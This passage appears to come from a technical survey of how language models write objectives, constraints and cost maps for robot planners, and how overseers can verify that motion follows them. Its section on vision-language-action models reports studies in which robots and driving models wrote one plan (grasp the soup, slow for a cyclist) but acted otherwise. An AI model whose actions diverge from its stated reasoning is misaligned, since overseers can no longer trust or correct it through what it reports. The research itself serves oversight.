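Squaring the shortfall, as Language to Rewards squares its residuals, makes the penalty almost zero for the first millimetres inside the margin. If each centimetre of encroachment shortens the path by k centimetres, the planner minimises w × v² − k × v, where w is the weight and v is the shortfall in centimetres. The minimum is at v = k/(2w). With k = 1 and w = 5, the hand settles one millimetre inside the margin. A higher weight shrinks that distance but never brings it to zero. This hardly matters for a vase, but an overseer who has read "ten centimetres" should know that the hand can come closer than that.

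### Objectives and constraints in the model's own formulas

*NARRATE* (Ismail, Arbues and colleagues, 2024) dropped the list of ready-made terms and added constraints. One call to GPT-4 splits the instruction into sub-tasks. Another writes mathematical expressions for each sub-task's objective and any equality and inequality constraints. An MPC program then minimises the objective subject to the constraints. As in Language to Rewards, users can also correct the system in words.

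In the paper's example, the gripper has to move on top of a blue cube without hitting a red or a green one. Written out, with x for the position of the gripper and d for the side of a cube, the problem is:

minimise |x − (x_blue + d upwards)|²

subject to d_min − |x − x_red| ≤ 0 and d_min − |x − x_green| ≤ 0

The objective pulls the gripper to a point one cube's length above the blue cube. Each constraint applies to one cube and holds when the gripper is at least d_min from it. The paper prints the upward offset with the opposite sign, which would put the target below the blue cube. This is probably a misprint, since the paper's code for another task has the sign right, but an overseer would have to notice a detail like this.

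The example sets d_min to half the side of a cube. If the cubes are four centimetres wide and x_red is the centre of the red one, the gripper must stay at least two centimetres from that centre. The cube's corners are about 3.5 centimetres from the centre, so the point that represents the gripper can pass through a corner without breaking the constraint. The planner's simplified model also ignores the gripper's width, because it treats the gripper as a single point that moves and turns. The optimizer will enforce the formula as written, which only keeps that point out of a sphere that fits inside the cube.

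The engineers require the gripper to stay above the table and within a speed limit, and GPT-4 can't alter either constraint. If GPT-4 writes an objective that pulls the gripper down through the table, the planner will lower the gripper only as far as the table.

Ismail and colleagues ran six simulated tasks 50 times each, with and without the constraints that GPT-4 writes. They gave the system the true positions of all objects. The last two tasks used two arms.

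| Task | Success with constraints | Success without | Collisions with constraints | Collisions without | VoxPoser success | Code as Policies success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack four cubes | 92% | 50% | 2% | 48% | 26% | 98% |
| Arrange cubes in an L | 58% | 24% | 12% | 66% | 0% | 10% |
| Build a pyramid | 76% | 32% | 2% | 58% | 16% | 16% |
| Clean a pan | 62% | 64% | 4% | 10% | 48% | 22% |
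| Move a wet sponge | 68% | 64% | 16% | 18% | 6% | 4% |
| Cook a steak | 30% | 0% | 30% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The comparison with and without constraints is the most informative, because nothing else in the system changes. On the three cube tasks, constraints cut collisions from an average of 57% of runs to 5% and more than doubled the success rate. They made almost no difference on the pan and sponge tasks. For the steak task, in which two arms carry a frying pan by its handles, GPT-4 wrote an equality constraint that keeps the grippers at their starting distance from each other. Without any constraints, the arms never completed the task.

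Constraints also cut the average time of successful runs on single-arm tasks from 38 seconds to 23. Without constraints, the prompts had to include an instruction to go above each object before reaching for it, which lengthened the robot's path.

The comparison with VoxPoser is less clear. Between 24% and 60% of VoxPoser's runs failed because the generated code raised an error, which never happened with NARRATE. This difference may be due as much to how well each system's prompts suited the new tasks as to any difference between maps and formulas.

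In ten attempts per task on a real arm, NARRATE succeeded 70% of the time with both the stack and the L, and 90% of the time with both the pyramid and the pan. All three failures with the stack were collisions, which Ismail and colleagues attribute to errors of up to about a centimetre in the cubes' estimated positions. A constraint keeps the gripper away from a cube's estimated position, and the formulas in the cube example include no allowance for error in that estimate.

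Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that nothing verifies the constraints GPT-4 writes, so the system can't guarantee safe execution. If GPT-4 leaves out a red cube, for example, the planner still receives a valid problem, but one that doesn't include the cube.

A program can check what a language model writes if somebody supplies a standard. In *T3 Planner* (Li and Zhao, 2025), language models write a route, a timetable and a controller for a simulated mobile robot. After each step, a program compares the result with a specification in signal temporal logic, a formal notation for conditions such as reaching a room within 30 seconds without touching a wall. If the result violates the specification, the model tries again. With the stronger reasoning models, the system succeeded in more than 93% of tests in one scenario and more than 97% in another.

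However, the test specifications were a language model's translations, which people had checked by hand. Li and Zhao also replicated AutoTAMP, an earlier system in which a language model translates instructions into the same logic without a human check. Most of its failures came from mistranslation. A verifier can catch a plan that violates the specification, but somebody still has to check that nothing, such as the vase, was left out of the specification.

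### Constraints on points instead of whole objects

*ReKep* describes objects by marked points. A centre point is enough to describe a cube but not a teapot, because pouring depends on where the spout is and how far the pot tilts. A vision model proposes points on the objects in view, and the system labels them with numbers on the camera image. GPT-4o receives the numbered image and writes Python functions that take the points' positions and return a number. A constraint holds when its function returns zero or less, as in NARRATE.

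Sub-goal constraints must hold at the end of a stage, and path constraints must hold throughout it. Pouring tea has three stages:

1. The gripper must end at the handle of the teapot.
2. The spout must end above the cup, and the teapot must stay upright on the way.
3. The teapot must end at the pouring angle.

GPT-4o writes operations on numbered points, such as the distance between two of them, but no coordinates. A tracker supplies the points' positions 20 times a second, and the optimizer recomputes the path about 10 times a second. If a constraint from an earlier stage no longer holds, for example because somebody has taken the cup out of the gripper, the system goes back to a stage whose constraints hold.

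A margin around the vase would be easy to write in this form, but it would be measured from a single point. Suppose GPT-4o writes a constraint that keeps the hand at least ten centimetres from point 5, which is on the near side of a vase 20 centimetres wide. The far side of the vase would be outside the margin. Covering the whole vase takes several points, and GPT-4o can only use points that the vision model has proposed.

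Engineers supply general collision avoidance as a separate cost, so it doesn't depend on GPT-4o. NARRATE's engineers put their own limits in constraints, which no objective can override. The mathematical formulation in *ReKep* reverses this by making the model's relations the constraints and collision avoidance one of several costs to minimize once those relations hold. If a badly chosen point puts the pouring position where the arm must brush the vase, the formulation allows the contact as long as it is the lowest-cost way to satisfy the constraints.

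Replacing GPT-4o's constraints with hand-written ones helped most with the tea task, where success rose from 3 to 8 attempts in 10. Across all tasks, point tracking caused the largest share of failures, because hands and objects often blocked the camera's view. Missing points and references to the wrong point also caused a considerable share, and the optimizer caused fewer. A reference to the wrong point is hard to catch from the code alone, because the reader needs the image to know which point "point 7" is.

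### How much freedom to give the model

Rickenbach, Lee and colleagues (2025) object in *DEMONSTRATE* that NARRATE needs worked examples that only trained engineers can write, and that small changes to the prompt can considerably alter its success rate. They kept NARRATE's first step, in which a language model splits the instruction into sub-tasks, but their model writes only sentences, such as "0.05 meters right of object one", instead of mathematics. An embedding model converts each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a small neural network converts these numbers into weights on a fixed set of cost features. The network learned this from 90 sub-tasks with 20 demonstrations each. The constraints also come from demonstrations and stay the same for every sub-task.

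The fixed structure allows a check before the robot moves. The system measures how well the demonstrated sub-tasks cover the new one, and if the match is poor, the language model has to plan again. After five failed attempts, the robot refuses the task. The drawer demonstrations covered distances from 4 to 12 centimetres. When asked to open the drawer by 5 centimetres, the robot opened it by 5.8, and when asked for 10, it managed 8.9. It refused a request for 15 centimetres. The check can stop the robot from attempting something far outside its training, but it can't show that the weights are right.

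On NARRATE's stacking, L and pyramid tasks, DEMONSTRATE succeeded in 88%, 60% and 80% of runs, about as often as NARRATE. On the pan task it succeeded in 94%, compared with NARRATE's 62%. Restricting the model therefore did little to reduce success on tasks that resembled the demonstrations. The causes of failure are harder to compare because the reported figures differ. Rickenbach and colleagues attribute failures in 22% of NARRATE's pyramid runs to collisions, whereas NARRATE's own table lists 2% collisions and 22% planning errors.

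DEMONSTRATE gives its language model less freedom than NARRATE does, but its objectives are harder to read. An engineer can check NARRATE's formula for the red cube line by line. A trained network produces DEMONSTRATE's weights from a sentence, and an engineer can't tell from that sentence why one feature received more weight than another.

In *M3P-R1* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the model writes far more, producing a whole optimization program with its unknowns, objective and constraints. It is a mixed-integer program, which means that some of the unknowns are yes-or-no choices, such as whether a drone passes through a particular region, and others are continuous, such as the drone's position. The model can call 23 ready-made functions for standard parts of the program, but it has to write its own constraints to connect one kind of movement to another, such as walking to a table and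 then reaching across it.

| System | What the language model writes | What it can't change |
|---|---|---|
| DEMONSTRATE | sentences describing sub-tasks | cost features, constraints and the network that sets the weights |
| Language to Rewards | targets for ready-made terms | the terms and their weights |
| ReKep | constraints on numbered points | costs for collisions, reach and path length |
| NARRATE | any objective and constraints | constraints on table height and speed |
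| M3P-R1 | a complete optimization program | the 23 functions it can call |

Engineers can check the right-hand column once for all later instructions, but somebody has to check the middle column again each time the model writes something. Fixed constraints are therefore a good place for limits that should apply to every task, such as a maximum speed near people. They are less useful for the vase, which matters only in some rooms and for some instructions. NARRATE's two fixed constraints, for example, wouldn't protect it.

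### Constraints that are reasonable separately and impossible together

Greater freedom also gives the model more ways to write a problem with no solution. Sun and colleagues reduced this risk by training a small open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, with feedback from the solver, rewarding it for programs that ran and whose solutions met the task's requirements. It succeeded in 91.7% of cases on tasks with one kind of movement and 80.9% on combined tasks. GPT-5.2, given instructions and an example but no such training, reached 65.3% and 40.3%. Since stronger models than GPT-5.2 existed by late 2026, this gap is better evidence that the training helps than that prompted models are limited.

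In a second baseline, Sun and colleagues gave language models expert-written programs, one for each kind of movement. The model only had to choose the right programs and predict the values that connect them, such as the point where two robots meet or where a gripper touches an object. This succeeded every time on single movements, but success on combined tasks fell to 55.6% with Qwen3-8B and 63.2% with GPT-5.2, because the predicted values often made a later step infeasible.

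Suppose a language model sets a drone's hovering point 1.2 metres from a target, but the arm that has to reach the target is only one metre long. The drone's program finds a safe route to that point, and the arm's program then has no solution. Each program is correct, and the hovering point looks sensible to anyone who doesn't compare it with the length of the arm. M3P-R1 can avoid this problem by not fixing the hovering point in advance. Its program requires that the drone can fly to the point and that the arm can reach the target from it, and the solver searches for a point that satisfies both.

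The same thing can happen with the drawer. A model might fix the point from which the hand approaches the handle and also require ten centimetres of clearance from the vase. Each constraint is reasonable, but no plan can satisfy both if the vase is within ten centimetres of that point. An overseer who reads the constraints one at a time won't find the conflict, because it depends on distances in the room. The solver can detect it, and a system that doesn't fix the approach point in advance may be able to avoid it.

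M3P-R1 is slow because it solves everything together. It needed about 20 seconds for a single movement and 100 seconds for a combined one, including the time to write the program. It also assumes that nothing in the scene moves, so unlike an MPC system, it can't respond when somebody nudges a vase. On real arms and drones, it succeeded in 35 of 40 trials. In one of the failures, the arm grazed a table because a scan had placed the table's edge about four centimetres from its true position.

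When M3P-R1 failed in simulation, it usually failed before producing a valid motion. In 42% of failures the program didn't run, in 30% it divided the space too coarsely for the solver to find a solution, and in 18% it used the wrong function. Only 10% of failures came from programs that ran and produced a motion with the wrong meaning, such as a drone passing an obstacle on the wrong side. Since the overall success rate was 84.8%, these failures made up about 1.5% of all tasks. Those are the cases in which an overseer gets no error message and would have to notice the mistake in the program or the planned path.

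## Whether the motion follows from the objective

The main argument for overseeing a robot through its written objective is that the overseer can see every way the language model affects the motion. The argument assumes that the optimizer acts only on the written objective, so the language model has no other way to affect the motion, and that the overseer can see that objective.

An overseer who relies on this argument doesn't need to know why the language model wrote a particular objective. Suppose a fault in training makes a model write objectives that send robot arms into vases. The fault can do damage only through the objective, for example by leaving out the repulsion around a vase, and an overseer could spot that omission without knowing about the training.

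The conclusion covers the language model's influence, which is less than the whole motion. A planner works like a function:

motion = P(M, x, s, ε)

Here M is the written objective, x the robot's measured state, s the settings engineers fixed in advance, and ε the random numbers many optimizers use. The first premise is that the language model's output enters only through M. Any route that bypasses M amounts to a fifth input. Even without one, someone who knows only M may mispredict the motion, because it also depends on the settings, the random numbers and the quality of the search.

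### Explanations that the movement need not follow

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) output actions directly, without a written objective. Some VLAs write a few sentences of reasoning before they move, and their developers have suggested that people could read and correct that text. The text can look much like a written objective, but the part of the network that produces the movements also receives the images and the instruction, so it can produce movements that don't follow from the text.

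Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, describe a robot that has to put soup and butter in a basket. It correctly writes that the soup is the next thing to pick up, but its arm grasps the cream cheese. On tasks like those in its training data, one version of their model always wrote a correct plan, and most failures came from movements that didn't follow the plan.

Their remedy is to draw ten candidate movement sequences, simulate each one and have GPT-4o compare the predicted end result with the text. The robot runs the first sequence that passes. With this check, it completed 94% to 97% of familiar tasks. When the camera angle and background changed, it completed 45%, over 17 percentage points more than the next best method. The check selects for results that match the text, but it doesn't show that the text produced the movement.

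Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, define that stricter property by intervention. Somebody overwrites the last step of the model's reasoning, z, with a different step, z′. The reasoning is faithful if

p(a | do(z = z′), o) = p(a | z′)

where a is the action, o is what the robot observes, and "do" marks a change made from outside. On the right-hand side o has disappeared. If a driving model's reasoning ends in "keep lane" and somebody changes that to "turn right", the car must turn right, with no second route by which the camera image could restore the original plan. Foutter and colleagues point out that consistency is not enough. A model can write text that agrees with its actions at every step and still compute the actions some other way.

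A model's written reasoning often doesn't match its actions. Foutter and colleagues edited a driving scene to put a cyclist in the road. One model wrote that it should slow down but sped up. Another, Alpamayo 1.5, wrote that it would yield but steered without braking. Across 66 scenes with similar hazards, the best of four models produced both suitable reasoning and a matching path in only 7.6% of cases.

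In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) intervened on DeepThinkVLA, a model for robot arms that writes new reasoning before every ten movements. In simulation, the model wrote in 81% of its texts that the hand would grasp or release something. In those cases, the fingers then moved the opposite way more often (14.9%) than the way the model had described (9.0%), and moved no more than 2 millimetres in the rest. Some of that stillness may be harmless, since a hand on its way to an object doesn't need to close yet.

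Karnik and colleagues also replaced the robot's reasoning text over 100 episodes. The robot succeeded in 86% of them with its own reasoning, 89% with corrected reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no reasoning. A test of this size could miss an effect of up to about ten points, but the results don't suggest that corrected reasoning helped more than gibberish.

The same model does follow its reasoning text under other conditions. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) gave DeepThinkVLA ten tasks that share one scene, so that only words determine the goal. Without interference, it succeeded in 97.3% of episodes. When they swapped the object names in the instruction, success fell to 11.5%. When they kept the swapped instruction but inserted the reasoning the model writes for the original one, success rose to 59.3%. They had predicted before the run that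 this would bring success within 5 to 15 percentage points of the undisturbed rate, but it remained 38 points below.

The two results are consistent if other inputs can outweigh the text. Karnik and colleagues left the true instruction in place, so the network could act on that and ignore the text. In Trinh and colleagues' experiment, the inserted reasoning was the only input that still named the right object. The text's influence also varies between models. Alpamayo 1.5, the model that steered past the cyclist without braking, drove on towards a yellow left-turn arrow because its reasoning mentioned only the green light for traffic going straight. It slowed down once Karnik and colleagues corrected the text. A system that automatically corrected the model's reasoning cut collisions from 15.3% to 10.7% in 300 difficult simulated drives.

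How far a VLA's text controls its movements therefore depends on the model, the task and the competing inputs, and people can find out only by experiment. With an optimizer, engineers can answer much of this question by reading the planner's list of inputs. VoxPoser's path search receives a grid of numbers but no camera image or instruction, so neither can override a person's edits to the grid.

### Routes around the objective

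VoxPoser as a whole satisfies the first premise less neatly than its path search does, because the language model also decides which sub-tasks to carry out and in what order. Huang and colleagues say they didn't study this part of the system extensively. Suppose a person asks the robot to move the vase aside and then open the drawer, and the model reverses the two. The drawer will hit the vase even if the map for each sub-task is correct. An overseer who inspects the maps one at a time won't find the mistake, because it is in their order. NARRATE and ReKep also depend on a model to divide the task into steps.

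Yu and colleagues avoided this bypass, though not on purpose. Language to Rewards cannot express an objective that changes over time, so a person gave the robot one command after another to have it put an apple in a drawer. The person chose the order and could watch each step before asking for the next.

VoxPoser's rotation, speed and gripper maps also affect the motion from outside the objective, since the planner applies them without weighing them against anything. Like the order of sub-tasks, they are written down, so an overseer who sees all the code can find them, even if a picture of attraction and repulsion leaves them out. An overseer cannot read a learned component, such as the door model that VoxPoser's robot acquired through practice, in the same way.

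The terms that engineers add contain nothing from the language model, so they don't count as a bypass, but they do change what the robot does with a given objective. On the real arm, Yu and colleagues' penalty on fast movement is a single line of reward code that calls a ready-made function. A reader can see that the penalty exists but has to look elsewhere for its formula. Engineers also pick the optimizer. A derivative-based one produces smoother and more accurate movements, while Predictive Sampling works better when a tiny change in movement changes the score abruptly, as when a finger touches an object or just misses it.

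### What the optimizer contributes

The choice of optimizer can determine whether the robot reaches its goal. In *Uncertainty Guided Exploratory Trajectory Optimization for Sampling-Based Model Predictive Control*, Poyrazoglu, Cao and colleagues (2026) had four optimizers drive a simulated vehicle across unfamiliar spaces, 20 metres square, with obstacles that formed dead ends. All four used the same number of sampled motions and the same cost function, which gave obstacles a weight of 1,000 and distance to the goal a weight of 10. They reached the goal in 54%, 60%, 64% and 88% of runs.

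MPPI (model predictive path integral control), which many robots use, had the lowest figure. It samples variations on its current plan and averages them, giving the best-scoring ones most of the weight. If the current plan is poor, the variations tend to be poor in the same way. In another test, the goal was directly behind the vehicle and the starting plan was to drive straight ahead. MPPI found no route in ten attempts, even in an empty space. According to the paper's text, every method succeeded in the empty space, but its table lists zero successes for MPPI. The new optimizer, which spreads its samples so that they lead to different places, succeeded every time.

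Poyrazoglu and colleagues then tested a one-fifth-scale truck on a real obstacle course and, as with the pendulum, the objective alone didn't determine the outcome. MPPI got stuck in all five trials, while log-MPPI, a variant that draws its random variations from a different distribution, reached the goal in all five.

Better sampling doesn't make up for a short horizon. The vehicles in these simulations planned four seconds ahead. Suppose one of them moves at half a metre per second and has reached the end of a three-metre dead end, with the goal one metre beyond the wall. If it stays put, it remains one metre from the goal. If it backs out, it will be three metres away after four seconds. Staying is the best plan within the horizon, and drawing more samples wouldn't change that. Backing out could score better only if the plan were long enough to include reaching the goal and spending some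 time there.

These failures make the motion harder to predict from the objective, but they don't hide anything the language model did. An engineer can diagnose them fairly easily by comparing the cost of the robot's plan with the cost of a plan from a slower, more thorough search. If the slower search finds a plan with a much lower cost under the same objective and horizon, the optimizer is at fault. If it doesn't, the engineer should check the objective or the horizon.

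### Changing the map and nothing else

Foutter and colleagues' definition suggests how to test a map. An engineer can keep the robot's starting position, the fixed settings and the random numbers the same, edit the map and predict how the motion will change. In a simulator, the engineer might move the repulsion around the vase 20 centimetres to the left, to an empty spot. The arm should then steer round the empty spot and no longer avoid the vase. If it still avoids the vase, some other part of the system is representing the vase.

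A motion that responds to the map may also respond to other things, so the second half of the test should keep the map fixed and change the instruction. The motion should not change. If the robot follows the new instruction anyway, the instruction is affecting the motion without going through the map. Trinh and colleagues ran a similar test on text by pairing one instruction with the reasoning for another.

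Their study also shows why the prediction should state the size of the expected effect and be written before the run. Correct reasoning raised success by 47.8 points. They note that without the written prediction, this gain would have looked like evidence that the reasoning carried nearly all the information about the goal.

### RECAST

Cho, Park and colleagues (2026), in *RECAST*, come closest to running such a test on a robot that moves by a map. Their system guides a four-legged robot to a goal while following instructions such as staying off the grass. A vision-language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, receives the camera image, the instruction and the direction of the goal, and makes four judgments. Each becomes a component map:

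| Component | What the model judges | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain (T) | how suitable each surface is to walk on | 0 to 1, high is good |
| Collision (C) | which objects are obstacles, and how serious | 0 to 1, high is bad, fading with distance |
| Heading (H) | which of seven vertical strips of the image to make for | 0 to 1, high is good |
| Gaps (P) | which pairs of objects the robot can pass between | 1, rising to 1.3 inside a gap |

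Two other vision models locate the surfaces and objects in the image. The system then multiplies the components to get the value of each cell:

V = T × (1 − C) × H × P / 1.3

Cho and colleagues call the result a cost map, although high values mark good places. A patch of pavement with a terrain score of 0.9 and a heading score of 0.8 would have a value of 0.9 × 0.8 / 1.3, or 0.55. Next to a person, where the collision score might be 0.7, the value would drop to 0.17. Grass with a terrain score of zero has a value of zero whatever its heading score, because the formula multiplies the two. VoxPoser uses a weighted sum instead, so attraction can outweigh repulsion.

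The vision-language model takes time to answer, so its judgments are one to three seconds old when the system uses them. The system keeps the map built from the older image the model judged, with all four components, and builds a second map from the latest image. For the second map, it finds the surfaces and objects again but reuses the old scores for terrain and collisions.

#### Three ways to move by the same map

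In the simplest version, an MPC program plans directly on the maps. In the other two, a trained network called a decoder proposes ten paths and a fixed formula picks one. Cho and colleagues tested all three in 85 simulated episodes in a hospital, an office, a warehouse and outdoors. The MPC version reached the goal in 71.8% of episodes, the version with a regression decoder in 77.6%, and the version with a diffusion decoder in 80.0%, compared with 66.7% for the best earlier method. In 35 runs with a real robot on a campus, the regression version succeeded in 77.1% and collided in 28.6%. NoMaD, the most successful earlier method in the campus tests, succeeded in 45.7% and collided in 42.9%.

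The MPC version best fits the first premise, because no trained network chooses or proposes its path. But it performed worse than the decoders in simulation. It collided in 30.6% of episodes, compared with 22.4% and 24.7% for the decoders, though it succeeded in only five to seven fewer episodes out of 85.

Besides the maps, the decoders receive camera images and a list of the objects and gaps that the vision-language model named. The model's output can therefore affect the ten proposals without passing through the maps.

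#### Who makes the final choice

Cho and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the regression version to see what each contributed:

| Version | Success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.6% | 22.4% |
| Terrain component only | 58.8% | 35.3% |
| Terrain and collision | 69.4% | 34.1% |
| Terrain, collision and heading | 74.1% | 22.4% |
| Old map only, never refreshed | 65.9% | 32.9% |
| Decoder sees only terrain, full map picks the path | 64.7% | 31.8% |
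| Decoder sees full map, only terrain picks the path | 64.7% | 28.2% |
| Decoder's own confidence picks the path | 14.1% | 29.4% |

The map clearly affects the motion, but its components don't always do what their names suggest. Adding the collision component raised success by more than ten points but prevented only one collision in 85 episodes, while adding the heading component prevented ten. Someone trying to reduce collisions with only the labels as a guide would probably have adjusted the wrong component.

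The last row shows the most striking result. When the decoder's classification head, which rates the decoder's ten proposals, made the final choice instead of the map, success fell to 14.1%, with the same decoder and safety check. Cho and colleagues conclude that the map must choose the path as well as inform the decoder. But the head learned only to imitate people's path choices in the training data, and it gets at most a hint of the goal's location from the heading component. With so little information about the goal, it would rarely choose a path that gets there, however well it judged the ground.

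The formula that replaces the head also uses more than the map. It multiplies a path's score on the current map, its score on the older map and a separate factor for pointing towards the goal:

score = r_current × r_old × exp(−angle / 45°)

Suppose one path scores 0.6 on both maps but points 60 degrees away from the goal, and another scores 0.4 on both and points straight at it. With the direction factor included, the first path gets 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.26, or 0.09, and the second gets 0.4 × 0.4 × 1, or 0.16. The robot takes the second path, though it scores lower on both maps. Part of the gap between 14.1% and 77.6% must come from the direction factor. When the formula used only the terrain component, success was 64.7%, so the other three components account for the remaining 13 percentage points.

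An overseer who studies the map that the vision-language model judged is looking at a scene the robot may already have left. With only this older map and no refreshed one, success fell from 77.6% to 65.9%, and the robot's average final distance from the goal rose from 4.1 to 5.9 metres. The loss may not come from outdated positions alone, because Cho and colleagues also retrained the decoder for this version and moved the safety check to the old map.

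#### The veto and the bumpy grass

Before it compares the ten paths, the system checks each one against the current map. It finds the tenth percentile of the values along the stretch just ahead of the robot, which is close to the worst value there. A path scores zero if this percentile falls below a threshold (0.35 in simulation, 0.15 on the real robot) or if the path lies wholly outside the camera's view. If all ten paths score zero, the robot stops.

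Cho and colleagues demonstrate the effect at night on a pavement where a person is blocking the way. When the instruction allowed the robot to use the grass if necessary, the grass became bright on the map and the robot turned left across it. When they added "never step onto the bumpy grass", the grass became dark. All ten proposed paths now crossed the grass or the area around the person, so the system rejected them and the robot stopped. In a second scene, an instruction to keep far from a construction fence enlarged the low-value area around it, and the robot chose a path over gravel.

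Cho and colleagues write that the instruction changed only the map and that the map changed the path. The demonstration doesn't quite establish this, because they changed the instruction and let the vision-language model redraw the map. The new instruction could also have changed the list of objects that the decoder receives, and therefore its ten proposals. To isolate the map's effect, they would have to keep the instruction the same and darken the grass on the map by hand. The robot's stop is better evidence than its turns, because the veto depends only on the current map. Low values on that map made the robot stop, whatever the decoder proposed.

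The veto was active in the version that collided in 29.4% of episodes, and it can't protect an object that is missing from the map.

### What designers would have to do

The first premise holds only if the planner receives nothing from the language model except the written objective. Engineers can check this in the planner's code. RECAST's current decoders don't meet this condition. A designer could withhold the object list from them, but the decoders would still receive the camera images, and a trained network might respond to those in ways that the map doesn't show.

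Commands for speed, orientation and grip should enter the cost, where the planner can weigh them. Where that is impractical, the overseer needs to see them next to the map, along with the complete, ordered list of sub-tasks. RECAST's separate factor for pointing at the goal could also go into the map. The heading component already represents the goal, so this factor counts it a second time outside the map, where an overseer looking at the map would not notice it. The display should also show the map the planner is currently using, with the planned path drawn on it, so that the overseer can see when the robot is stuck in a dead end.

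Designers should run both halves of the intervention test before release and again whenever they change the planner, because a change that improves performance can also introduce a bypass. For example, a team would adopt RECAST's decoders because they raised success and cut collisions.

A team that does adopt them can still use a fixed program to veto paths. The map then limits what the robot may do but no longer determines the path. An overseer who marks the grass as forbidden can expect the robot to reject paths across it, but marking the gravel as perfect ground doesn't guarantee that the robot will use it, because the ten proposals might not include a path over gravel.

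## Whether the objective is right about the scene and the intention

A robot can pass both halves of the intervention test, so that its motion follows from the map and nothing else, and still break the vase. The detector may make a grounding error, placing the vase 20 centimetres from where it stands, so that the arm steers round an empty spot. Or the map may contain a specification error, with the vase in the right place but weighted so low that the arm knocks it over to shorten its path by a few centimetres.

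An engineer can tell a grounding error from a wrong objective by giving the planner the true positions of the objects, taken from a simulator or measured by hand in a real room. If the robot then does what the person wanted, the grounding was at fault. If it still misbehaves, and a more thorough search finds no better plan, the objective is wrong. A grounding error may call for a better detector and a wrong objective for an added term, and neither fix corrects the other fault. On VoxPoser's real robot, most errors came from perception.

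### A map with many errors and a robot that usually arrives

In *NavPatch*, Sun, Tao and colleagues (2026) counted the grounding errors on a working robot's map. Their wheeled robot starts with a conventional costmap, which a laser scanner fills in. The scanner records what the laser hits, which isn't always what the robot should avoid. A cable on the floor may be too low for the laser to hit, a curtain the robot could push through looks like a wall, and a traffic cone marks off a larger area than it occupies.

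A vision-language model, Qwen3-vl-flash, processes the camera image every five seconds. It lists the kinds of object that matter and, for each, selects a correction that adds an obstacle, removes one, or extends one by 0.3, 0.8 or 1.5 metres. A detector then searches for the listed objects about six times a second, and the laser and a depth camera locate them.

The system scores each sighting by multiplying three fractions, which reflect how much of the object's outline lies away from the edge of the image, how many three-dimensional points support it (16 count as enough), and how many of those points belong to one cluster. It discards sightings that score below 0.40 and changes the map only once the remaining scores add up to at least 1.0 within a second and a half. A distant cable with only eight points might score 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.94, or 0.42, so the system would need three such sightings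 to put it on the map. The score depends on the quality of the measurements and not on whether the label is correct, so a box that the detector mistakes for a cone can score as well as a real cone.

The robot drove through five arrangements of objects, ten times each. Sun and colleagues had marked the true position of every relevant object and the correction it needed. A correction counted as false if no marked object matched it in both type and position, to within 25 centimetres. An object counted as missed if it was visible during the run but never received the right correction.

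| Arrangement | Objects | Successful runs | False corrections | Missed objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed A | 4 | 70% | 42.2% | 35.0% |
| Mixed B | 5 | 70% | 37.3% | 34.7% |
| Mostly obstacles to add | 3 | 100% | 47.3% | 3.3% |
| One curtain to remove | 1 | 100% | 27.3% | 20.0% |
| Mostly obstacles to extend | 4 | 90% | 38.5% | 20.0% |
| All | 17 | 86% | 40.7% | 24.9% |

The robot succeeded in 86% of runs even though two in five corrections to its map were false, because a planner's route depends on only part of the map. Many of the false corrections concerned distant objects, which cover few pixels, and Sun and colleagues report that many errors lay outside the corridor the robot drove through. The arrangement with the highest share of false corrections had no failed runs. Failures were more closely associated with missed objects, and the two mixed arrangements had the most failed runs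 and the most missed objects.

The measure of success was also lenient. A run succeeded if the robot reached its goal without a collision and went through the curtain, if there was one to remove. A robot that drove through the area a cone was meant to close off would still have counted as a success, and 19 of the 42 missed corrections were extensions of this kind. In the arrangement with a single curtain, two of the ten runs had no accurate correction, yet the robot drove through the curtain in all ten. Perhaps a correction more than 25 centimetres out of place still cleared enough of the curtain.

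A robot's success rate is weak evidence that its map is correct, because it reflects only the parts of the floor the robot has crossed. A new goal in the same room could send the robot through areas where the map is wrong. To judge the map, an overseer has to compare it with the objects in the room. If the planned path is drawn on the map, the overseer only needs to check the objects near that path, but has to check again whenever the path changes.

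### What filtering can and can't repair

Sun and colleagues also ran three simpler versions of the system 50 times each, for a total of 200 runs including the original 50. One version changed the map after every sighting. Another ignored sightings with low scores, and the third instead required sightings to accumulate over time before it changed the map.

| Version | Successful runs | False corrections | Missed objects | Sightings that changed the map |
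|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every sighting | 70% | 68.4% | 22.4% | 95.4% |
| Scores only | 66% | 64.6% | 24.1% | 88.6% |
| Accumulation only | 54% | 54.1% | 27.6% | 5.9% |
| Both (NavPatch) | 86% | 40.7% | 24.9% | 6.9% |

The third version made fewer false corrections than the first two but still had the lowest success rate. It kept its corrections whether they were right or wrong, and sometimes made the right ones too late. An overseer might have trusted its stable map more than the flickering one, even though the robot performed better with the flickering one. The full system's lead over the first version is eight runs in 50, so chance could account for some of it.

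Filtering cut false corrections by more than a third but left the share of missed objects almost unchanged, because it can only reject sightings. In many of the missed cases, the vision-language model had named the right object and correction, but the detector failed to find the object reliably.

A missed object doesn't appear on the map. Every cell in VoxPoser's avoidance map starts at zero and stays there if the space is free, if nobody asked the detector to look for the object there, or if the detector looked and missed it. An overseer can notice a patch of colour over the wrong object, but a missing patch looks like empty table. Some costmaps mark cells as unknown, but this usually means the sensors haven't covered the area. A laser may well have covered the floor around a cable without detecting the cable.

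The information an overseer needs is often elsewhere in the system. If the model queried the detector for a floor cable and got no result, a display could list "floor cable: not found" beside the map. The robot could also slow down until it found the cable or a person dismissed the warning. Such a list wouldn't help with objects the model never named.

Delay causes further errors. NavPatch's robot can travel at up to 0.8 metres per second, so it may cover four metres in the five seconds or so between answers from the vision-language model. Meanwhile, the detector keeps searching new views for the old phrases and sometimes matches them to unrelated parts of the image. This is hard to avoid because the models are slow. *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (Cai, Yamasaki and Xiao, 2026) puts their delay at between hundreds of milliseconds and several seconds, while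 robots among people need to replan about ten times a second or faster. The planner therefore reuses the latest answer until a new one arrives. With five seconds between answers, as in NavPatch, it would replan about 50 times using the same judgment of the scene.

### What the model may change on the map

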